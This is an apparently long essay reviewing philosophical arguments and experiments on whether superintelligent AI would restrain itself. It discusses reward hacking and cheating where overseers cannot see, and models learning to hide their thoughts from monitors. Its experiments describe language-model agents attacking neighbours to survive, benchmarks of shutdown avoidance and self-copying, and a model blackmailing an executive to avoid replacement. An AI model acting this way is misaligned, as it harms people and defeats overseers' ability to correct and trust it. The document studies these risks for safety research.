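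Kant, the most influential rationalist, held that an agent can recognise by reason alone that some acts are wrong, and can refrain from them for that reason. In one of his examples, you borrow money and promise to repay it, knowing you never will. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so you can succeed only by making an exception of yourself. Kant also imagines a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering, yet helps them because it is his duty. He thinks this man's help has a moral worth that help given only from sympathy lacks.

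Kant's test is less helpful against a machine with an alien goal. A paperclip maximiser could consistently want every agent to make paperclips, so it would not be making an exception of itself. Modern Kantians also argue that anyone who sets goals must value the capacity to set them, and must therefore respect that capacity in others. The AI could answer that it values its own capacity to set goals only because that capacity leads to more paperclips.

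The psychological evidence favours Hume on the whole, since psychopathic people seem to have nearly normal moral knowledge but much less moral motivation. A Kantian can object that they are not fully rational, since many are impulsive and neglect their own future as well as other people's welfare. A superintelligence would not be impulsive or neglect its own future. Studies of humans therefore can't rule out that a far better reasoner would be motivated by its moral knowledge.

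### Two ideas of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) turn this possibility into an objection to the whole case for AI risk. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think the word "intelligence" means something different in each.

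The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, while the premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, which is the ability to do everything humans can do, only better. That includes asking whether a goal is worth having. Müller and Cannon doubt that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could become so dangerous, and they see no reason why one with general intelligence would keep a monstrous goal.

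They compare the two kinds to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program resembles the soldier because it knows nothing beyond the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to realise that it could win more games by seizing power stations, which would take a general's ability to see the wider situation. Humans who look beyond a chess game sometimes let a child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up.

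Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. People who worry about AI risk suppose that it might think, "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning," but not that it might think some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to allow for the first thought and not the second.

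Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could have both thoughts, and that the question is whether it would accept them. Greater intelligence makes some statements harder to believe, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that valued only winning at Go, "better" would mean "leads to more wins at Go". It would then be false that some things are better than winning, and the AI's intelligence would lead it to reject the idea.

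For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal without changing it. It would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead only by comparing how many paperclips each goal would produce, and switching would usually mean fewer. Häggström does allow for exceptions. In one example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

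This is a good reply to the objection that the argument depends on two meanings of "intelligence". An AI can think broadly enough to see that power stations would help it win, and still judge everything by whether it helps it win. But the reply assumes that the AI has a fixed final goal and knows what it is. Humans often don't, and they change their aims when they find that an old ambition no longer satisfies them. An AI with unclear, competing aims might do the same, although it wouldn't necessarily become kinder.

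Häggström accepts that objective moral truths might affect the risk, but only if they exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) reports how philosophers who specialise in such questions answered a 2020 survey. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right gives a person some motive or reason to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to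 reject internalism.

Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't protect us. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could write brilliant papers but have no inclination to behave well. They say that such a professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, and only uses moral words as other people do. Likewise, internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. It only implies that the superintelligence didn't sincerely mean what it said.

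Objective morality might not favour human survival either. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized, an AI that obeyed it might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way for humans and converting everything else. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

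A more practical form of the objection is that intelligence and morality tend to develop together, even if one could in principle exist without the other. In his own summary of the paper, Dung mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. However, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. When a prison psychologist gave IQ tests to the leading defendants at Nuremberg, all scored above average, and several above 130.

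The philosopher Peter Railton bases a similar argument partly on psychopathy. He suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, so a highly capable AI might be hard to build without moral sensitivity. But the small correlations that Marshall and colleagues found support that claim only weakly. Dung replies that being able to recognise what is right is different from wanting to do it. He points out that developers can already train the same kind of system to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing AIs have learned to move endlessly in circles because that earned more points than playing the game properly.

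Dung leaves open whether this independence would last. Training a system to handle the full range of real problems might require a narrower set of rewards than training it to win a video game, which could limit the goals a superintelligence might have. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that minds that reflect on their goals might tend to settle on one of a limited number of final goals. If so, developers would need to find out which of these are good for people and make sure that an AI began close enough to a good one to settle on it.

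## Whether an AI would have human-like restraints, and whether they can be built in

Evolution gave people feelings that discourage them from harming one another, and parents, neighbours and courts reinforce those feelings. An AI would have similar restraints only if it learned them from people during training or if its developers built them in. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, expects neither to happen by default. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever it stood to gain, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He agrees that today's language models are not like this, but he thinks a superintelligence would get its abilities differently.

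### Imitation and search

An AI acting at random would almost never start a successful company or a new science. An AI that can do such things must have some way of finding the rare actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two ways are practical.

One source of human-like restraint is imitation. Developers train a language model to predict what people will write next, and the model then writes what it predicts. It acquires people's skills this way, and because most people aren't ruthless, it acquires their restraint too.

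The other is search, in which the AI has a goal and looks for actions that will achieve it, as chess programs do. Search brings no restraint, because it will use any means that the goal doesn't rule out. If the goal is to make someone happy, drugging them by force might work. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described real cases of this kind. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the underside of the red block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

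Finally, Byrnes argues that only search can take an AI far beyond what people know. In his view, language models that keep relying on imitation will never become superintelligent, and companies will eventually build another kind of AI that does. Companies might instead make language models superintelligent, but they would have to add search to do it. He expects the new kind of AI, but thinks the AI would be ruthless either way.

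Byrnes argues that an AI that searches for ways to achieve its goals would be ruthless. People are an obvious counterexample, because they also search for ways to achieve their goals, and they built a civilisation without most of them being sociopaths. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts that prevent this, and that nobody knows how to write the equivalent for an AI. This is reasonable, but it narrows his claim to AIs whose developers fail to give them the right motives.

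### Whether an imitator could outgrow its teachers

Byrnes thinks language models as we know them would fail a test in which someone seals millions of AIs in a box with a simulated world and opens it thousands of years later. Humans have passed a similar test: they invented writing, science and industry with no teachers from outside and much the same brains they had 30,000 years ago.

A commenter objected that a perfect imitation of a human would pass, because humans did. Byrnes answers that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but not the learning process that took Joe from one to the other. The model learns category theory without learning how to master a subject that nobody has invented yet. He doesn't think written notes would make up for this. If a long line of people each had an hour to help invent linear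 algebra and could leave notes for the next person, none of them would have time to absorb the earlier ideas well enough to add to them.

A language model that helps discover something no human knew still falls short of the sealed box, because it has drawn on centuries of human learning. The discovery also doesn't show whether the model's ability came from imitation or reinforcement learning, since developers use both in training. If the ability came mostly from imitation, Byrnes underestimated what imitation can do. If it came mostly from reinforcement learning, search is already taking language models past human knowledge, and his theory implies that their restraint should be weakening.

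Imitation and search may not be the only routes to superintelligence. One commenter pointed out that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which is neither copying others nor pursuing a goal. Byrnes says that if another plausible route existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is weak evidence, because the field has changed its main method within the past decade.

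### Whether human goals would survive further training

Even if superintelligence requires search, developers could start with a model that imitates people and train it further. Several of Byrnes's commenters thought its goals might stay human-like during that training. People's existing values affect what they learn from experience. A scientist trying to cure a disease gets better at achieving goals, but she also notices when a promising shortcut would hurt her patients, and this affects what she learns from it. An AI that began with a decent character might likewise judge its progress by decent standards. One commenter put the chance that this would work for AIs based on language models at more than 50%, though he was less sure about superintelligence.

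Byrnes replies that an AI that kept learning for centuries would need some test of which new ideas to keep, or its mistakes would pile up. That test would in effect become its goal. As the AI kept learning from the test, what it had learned from people would matter less and less.

The commenter proposed continuing to train the AI's character as it learned. If such training always made up, say, 5% of what the AI learned from, its influence would not have to fade to nothing. This seems a fair answer to the dilution argument, which assumes that the test has nothing to do with how the AI treats people. But somebody would have to judge whether the AI's character was still good. An AI that judged itself might drift without noticing, and human judges might not be able to follow what it was doing.

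Byrnes argues that human-like goals would disappear and his commenters argue that they would last, but neither side has shown that it is right. Human mathematicians can spend their whole careers judging ideas by whether the proofs work, and they don't become ruthless as a result. However, their social instincts stay active throughout, and Byrnes doubts that an AI would have anything equivalent.

### The case for imitators

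Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to wipe out humanity. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept its extinction, so an AI that took over and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six counterarguments, most of which suppose that part of the imitator develops its own aims and takes control of the rest.

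A commenter on their paper objected that nobody has ever taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so the fact that it hasn't happened is weak evidence of what people, or a good imitation of them, would do with the power of a superintelligence. The commenter would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's broad consent if they could keep it. This is a good objection to the first half of the argument but not to the second, because a person who seized the world would probably still want other people in it. The commenter agreed that most people would not want humanity to die out.

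Cohen and Hutter disagree with Byrnes less than their title suggests. They too think that AIs trained to plan long-term and be as competent as possible could make human extinction likely. They conclude that governments should restrict those AIs and leave imitators alone. Byrnes expects companies to build the dangerous kind anyway, because an AI that can make discoveries by itself would be worth a lot of money.

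Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a different case for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that uses a language model to reason and keeps its goals, plans and memories in ordinary language. In a well-known 2023 simulation, researchers put 25 such agents in a small virtual town. They told one, Isabella, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and she invited the others, some of whom came.

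Developers can give a language agent a goal in English instead of designing a reward that might miss what they meant. An agent told to stack a red block on a blue one would be unlikely to turn a block upside down. The model has learned what people mean by such requests, and much of what they value, from how they use language. People can also read the agent's plans and look for anything alarming.

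This is a strong reply to the worry that an AI would misunderstand its instructions, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would care about them. A person with psychopathic traits can understand what others value and be unmoved by it. An agent with a kind goal in its notes will act kindly only if its language model acts on those notes, and its written plans may leave out the real reasons for a decision. Whether the model acts on its notes and whether the plans include its real reasons both depend on how developers train it.

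### What more reinforcement learning changes

Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did when these optimists wrote. They give a model problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever reasoning leads to a correct answer. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover a model trained this way, because developers no longer reward the model only for resembling a human.

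Byrnes's theory predicts that this will gradually wear away what models learned from people. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he notes that models with such training have often lied and cheated. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise reports early signs of models that seem to care about something like the reward itself. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore how this could happen. In the toy model, reasoning about how to get reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if training covers a wide enough variety of tasks. One explanation is that a habit like checking one's code helps with only some tasks, while working out what the grader will reward helps with all of them. The toy model shows that this is possible, but it can't show how much variety a real AI's training would need.

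The same trend could also prove Byrnes wrong if reinforcement learning came to supply most of a model's ability and the model stayed considerate. When a commenter asked whether he would then change his mind, Byrnes replied that he would definitely be confused if a company skipped imitation, trained a capable model by reinforcement learning alone, and got one that wasn't psychopathic. He said he would probably be confused if a model were still decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any human language.

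He doesn't accept the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning as a measure of how much it contributes to a model's abilities. After a long attempt at a problem, the model may learn only whether its answer was right, whereas in predicting text it is corrected at every word. A company could therefore use most of its computing power for reinforcement learning while most of the model's ability still came from imitation. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test because there is no agreed way to measure how much of an ability came from each source.

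### Why rewarding good behaviour may not produce it

Developers could try to make an AI good through reinforcement learning, by rewarding honesty and punishing lies. But they can only punish the lies they notice, and Byrnes argues that this teaches the AI to avoid getting caught.

As an invented example, suppose an AI does 100 tasks, and its overseers would notice cheating on 90 of them. Per task, it scores 1 point for honest work and 2 for unnoticed cheating, and loses 5 if its cheating is noticed.

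| What the AI does | Score |
|---|---|
| Never cheats | 100 |
| Always cheats | −430 |
| Cheats only on the ten tasks where nobody would notice | 110 |

The third policy scores highest, so training favours it. Better oversight narrows the gap but closes it only if the overseers notice all cheating. If they missed cheating on one task, the careful cheat would still score 101.

One of Byrnes's commenters objected that cheating may not be worthwhile if opportunities are rare and the punishment is severe. The example partly supports this. If the AI wrongly believes it is safe to cheat on two of the ten tasks, its score falls to 96, which is lower than if it had been honest. But a more capable AI would make fewer such mistakes. Byrnes also admits that training doesn't always find the highest-scoring policy, so an AI might settle into honesty before it discovers selective cheating.

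Developers can set traps for an AI by offering it what looks like a safe chance to misbehave and punishing it if it takes the chance. Byrnes compares this to guards catching a prisoner several times as he tries to escape. The prisoner learns which escape plans fail, but he will still walk out if a riot leaves the gates open.

Overseers could also look inside the AI and reward it for what it is thinking. People can't read one another's minds, but they can examine an AI's internal workings and rerun its decisions under different conditions. Byrnes thinks such tools could reveal a dishonest AI, but that training the AI on what they show might teach it to hide its thoughts. Even so, he believes evolution used a crude version of this method on people.

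### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the brain as a reinforcement learning system with dozens of built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He proposes that one circuit deep in the brain produces four social rewards. The reward a person gets depends on whether they regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

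| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend, or someone you admire** | Sympathy Reward: you feel good when they feel good and bad when they feel bad | Approval Reward: you feel good when they are pleased with you and bad when they are not |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy upsetting them |

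The circuit is hypothetical, and nobody has yet identified the groups of brain cells that would form it, but the everyday behaviour it is meant to explain is familiar.

Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering. It also tempts them to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is unimportant or not really a person, because doing so also stops the bad feeling. People feel more sympathy for those who seem important.

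Approval Reward is strongest face to face. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) gives the example of talking to Zoe, whose pleasure or annoyance with you immediately feels good or bad. Just imagining what she would think produces the same feeling. Byrnes believes this happens to most people thousands of times a day, and is why they take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. Someone saving up for a car, for example, can enjoy feeling sensible months before getting it.

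He uses the fear of spiders to explain the effect of imagination. Genes can build a brain that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but they can't build a detector for a spider somewhere behind you. If only the sight felt bad, you would soon learn to close your eyes. Instead, the brain learns to predict the reaction from related thoughts, so knowing the spider is there feels bad too. In the same way, the thought of Zoe's disapproval can feel bad even if she will never find out what you did.

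If a trainer presses a reward button whenever they see an AI follow a rule, the AI learns to be seen following rules, because the reward depends on what the trainer sees. A person's Approval Reward differs because it depends partly on the person's own thoughts, which they can't hide from their own brain.

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, thinks evolution may not have needed a special circuit to produce empathy. In his view, a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will naturally respond to other people's feelings as if they were its own, because the two situations are similar. If he is right, an AI might develop empathy without anyone designing it. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Some intelligent people also have very little empathy, which counts against Millidge's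 view if he means that any capable mind will develop it.

### How copying these drives could go wrong

Byrnes would like to give AIs something like Sympathy and Approval Reward and leave out the two drives that make people enjoy hurting enemies. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) considers how this could fail.

An AI with only sympathy would want people to feel pleasure, whether or not they wanted it to interfere. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. It might also kill everyone, even though it was not indifferent to them, and fill space with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval counteracts this in humans, because most people would be ashamed to force happiness on someone who had refused it.

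The AI might also care about the wrong things. People seem to have built-in responses to faces, voices and ways of moving, which make them care about their families and ignore bacteria. Their concern for creatures in between, such as flies, varies from person to person. An AI whose responses were too narrow might treat people the way people treat bacteria. If its responses were too broad, it might divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes suggests training it to respond to human faces and speech, which existing software can already recognise. That should help in a world of ordinary people, but it is unclear how the AI would regard uploaded minds or people it had altered.

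Byrnes went back and forth longest on the danger that restraint may work only between parties of roughly equal power. He writes that when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so the idea of being caught might not deter it. An AI that wanted admiration could also get more of it by altering people's brains than by deserving it.

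Against this, Byrnes notes that people care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can deceive or brainwash a cartoon character. He also dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is happy to annoy people by openly disagreeing with them. This suggests to him that he really cares about being an honest person. He concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. His evidence is mostly introspection, and no human has ever had as much power over others as a superintelligence would.

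An AI's desire for a particular outcome might also slowly override its desire to behave well. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms might nudge those norms over many years until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes answers that an AI with foresight could notice this happening and disapprove of it. He adds that there should be a useful range between sympathy so strong that it overwhelms everything else and sympathy so weak that it does nothing, but nobody knows where that range is.

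His favourite plan is to build an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it, and then to ask that AI how to prevent a catastrophe. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the alternatives seem worse to him.

One reader suggested making AIs risk-averse rather than kind, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. This could work as long as a takeover might fail, but Byrnes points out that an AI that could take what it wanted without risk wouldn't need the payment.

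### Maternal instincts and built-in obedience

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has popularised a simpler version of the idea. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep much cleverer AIs submissive, and that developers should give them something like maternal instincts. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. He repeated the proposal in 2026.

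Comparing an AI to a mother addresses the problem of unequal power, since a mother doesn't need to fear her baby to look after it. But a mother's care is selective and favours her own children, and the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented mothers in many societies who abandoned newborns when they had too little support. Mothers also often overrule their children, and an AI that cared for humanity in this way might keep everyone alive but let them decide very little.

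Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan. LeCun wants to build AIs that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within limits that developers hardwire. These limits would serve the same role as instincts in animals. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

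Hinton wants an AI that would look after people even if they couldn't control it, while LeCun wants one that stays under their control. LeCun's two main limits could also conflict, for example if someone ordered the AI to hurt somebody else. Byrnes objects that LeCun's design leaves a central problem unsolved, because an AI that plans how to meet its objectives will look for gaps in whatever its developers have written down. A rule against running people over is fairly easy to define, but nobody has written a definition of empathy that a superintelligence couldn't satisfy in some horrible way.

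The philosopher Paul Thagard objects to Hinton's proposal on other grounds, arguing that computers lack the biology of care. In mammals, hormones such as oxytocin help prepare a mother to respond to her young. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups, but in 1979 Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange found that injecting oxytocin into their brains could make many of them start mothering.

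Developers can't copy this by giving a computer hormones, as Thagard rightly says, but the rat experiment also suggests that a fairly simple signal can change what an animal wants, and a program could contain a signal with the same effect. Whether the program would feel anything is separate from whether it would protect people. Researchers have already found patterns in language models that work somewhat like emotions. The more serious difficulty is that human kindness may also depend on growing up slowly, in a human body, among other people. Byrnes accepts that this may be true and that, if so, copying the brain's rewards might not be enough.

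### Machines with something to lose

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that efforts to give machines empathy have focused on recognising feelings and responding politely, which could produce something like a sociopath. They propose making robots vulnerable, so that they have to keep internal conditions such as energy within safe limits and treat any departure as harm. A robot like this could then learn to connect signs of distress in others with its own.

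In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents that each had to keep their own energy at a healthy level. The agents helped their partners, for example by sharing food, only when a partner's condition directly affected their own. Being able to see the partner's condition did not by itself lead them to help.

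Agents that only knew about their partner's distress did nothing to help, which fits the distinction between understanding a feeling and being moved by it. But Yoshida and Man built in the connection between the agents' wellbeing. The experiment shows that such a connection can produce helping in very simple worlds, but it leaves open whether a vulnerable machine would develop one on its own.

Vulnerability could also make an AI more dangerous. A machine that people can hurt has a reason to protect itself from them, and a superintelligence could make itself much harder to damage. If people's distress caused it discomfort, it might help them, but it might find it easier to stop itself from feeling the discomfort, much as people look away from suffering. To prevent this, developers would have to make the AI want to go on caring, which is the problem they hoped vulnerability would solve.

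## What experiments with current AI models show

Researchers can test whether today's language models take resources from others when supplies run short, and whether anything like an emotion makes them more or less likely to do harm. The results are relevant to step 2 of the chain (an AI's desire for resources) and step 5 (the lack of anything like a conscience to restrain it).

### Agents running out of energy

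Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight language models as agents in a simulated grid of 900 squares. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put. It gains 50 by reaching a food source and dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to its neighbours, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive or give them any other goal.

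In the harshest trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that killed its neighbour could live a little longer. Masumori and Ikegami also ran the trials with a sentence added to the prompt telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
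| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, which they picked up from human writing. They think GPT-4o attacked less under the "game" prompt because it no longer took the threat seriously. But their reported averages suggest only six trials for each model and prompt, with GPT-4o attacking once under the "game" prompt and five times under the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The agent also had no other purpose and was told that it was about to die and could kill. Many survival stories begin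 this way, so a model trained to continue human writing might continue this one as such stories usually go, without wanting anything.

They also write that larger models are more aggressive, but their figures hardly support this. Five of the eight models never attacked in these trials, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the strongest.

In another experiment, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, they complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went every time. Holding back doesn't prove that an agent valued its life for its own sake, since a dead agent may never reach the treasure. And because the models that always went were among the strongest, the experiment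 gives no sign that better models try harder to survive.

The most relevant result for step 2 came from a larger simulation, in which agents could reproduce up to a population of 60. GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring even though they had enough. The least certain part of step 2 is whether an AI would keep seeking more once it had enough, and these two models from the same company differed on that.

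### Sharing a fishery

Agents can also deprive one another of resources without attacking. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which several language-model agents repeatedly choose how much to take from a shared resource, such as a fishery or pasture, which collapses if they take too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource. Most failed because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. The paper also describes a version in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse of a shared energy supply as a failure of coordination, and checks by calculation that the agents could have sustained the supply.

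The agents ruined one another and themselves because they planned badly. Their behaviour looks superficially like what proponents fear, but proponents expect the harm to come from an AI that plans well. A superintelligence that needed fish would keep the fishery going, but it might not leave any for people.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five AI agents share a fishery, write laws for it and vote on them. The laws can limit catches, move resources between agents or exile an agent. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round for 12 rounds. The fish left after each catch double in number, up to the lake's capacity. In the easiest version, the lake can supply 50 units a round and the agents need 35. In the harshest, its capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28, enough for four agents.

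Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight models. A run succeeded if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if someone was exiled. In the easiest version, laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, but this result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, laws barely helped.

| Conditions in the harshest version | Success rate |
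|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15% |
| Majority vote, with longer reasoning before decisions | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with 100 units in a common reserve | 27.5% |

Longer reasoning and the reserve each led to 11 successes. All 11 successful groups that reasoned for longer removed at least one member, while ten of the 11 with a reserve kept all five. A reserve of 100 units would feed one agent for 14 rounds, so a group could make up the shortfall without anyone giving up much, and agents given that option almost stopped proposing exile. This mildly supports the view that an AI with slight concern for people would spare them if doing so took few resources. But the agents still had to vote to share the reserve, and most groups that had one failed anyway.

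Across all the ordinary runs with voting, 17% of the agents' proposals were bills to exile a named member, and fewer than 2% of those bills passed. To find out why, Rehm varied only what one law did and what the voters saw. When a preview immediately showed who would be exiled, the law won 8% of votes. When the exile would happen only in some later crisis, so the preview named nobody, it won 55%. Showing voters the law's full code didn't close the gap, although most of them then described the exile correctly in their own words.

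The agents' reluctance to harm one another seems to have depended partly on seeing a particular victim, as human sympathy often does. This matters for the risk of human extinction as a side effect, because an AI that covered farmland with solar panels would never see a list of the people who would starve.

The agents were also more willing to sacrifice others than themselves. In seven of the eight models, agents supported their own bills less often when the preview showed that they themselves would be removed. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85% of the time when another agent would be removed, but only 3% of the time when it would be removed itself. Yet agents' support for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single sentence added to the prompt, such as one about duty to the community. A note that removal required due process reduced their support more than a note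 that the removed agent would die. These results give little evidence of a stable will to survive or a stable concern for others.

### Instrumental goals at different stages of training

In 2025 He and colleagues created a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including avoiding shutdown, self-copying, and pretending to share people's aims. A second model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

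*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* used the benchmark to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, through its training. The model's developers have released versions from many stages, and the paper tested 16 of them on the same 76 tasks.

| Stage of training | Answers that showed instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38% |
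| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| After 800 steps | 22% |
| Finished model | 12% |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% before these later stages to 22% at the end.

If reinforcement learning steadily wore away the restraint that models learn from people, as Byrnes's theory suggests, the rate should have kept rising. But this is a weak test of the theory, because the training rewarded correct answers, and extra resources or a longer life do little to help an AI solve an equation. The experiment also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Models' reasoning often gets longer during this kind of training, so some of the later answers may have been cut off before the model settled on a plan.

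The judging was also unreliable. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the 200-step peak. Some tasks also come close to requesting bad behaviour. In one, an AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and the instructions invite it to include steps that people might not immediately notice. Answers to such tasks show what a model can be led to write, which may be quite different from what it would do.

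### Emotions inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found what they call functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are internal patterns that affect the model's behaviour much as emotions affect a person's, whether or not the model feels anything. They sometimes restrain the model and sometimes have the opposite effect.

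They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons, starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. The pattern for an emotion is a long list of numbers, called a vector:

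"desperate" vector = average activity in the desperate stories − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories share simply because they are stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose approaches a lethal level, though only the number in the message changes. The "loving" vector becomes more active just before the model replies to someone in distress.

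To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers used steering, which adds some of a vector to the model's internal activity while it works. They first had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, and gave each one a score like a chess player's Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

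Anthropic's researchers then tried steering in a test where the model could blackmail someone. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does.

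| Change to the model's activity | Effect |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail |
| More "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |
| Somewhat more "angry" | More blackmail |
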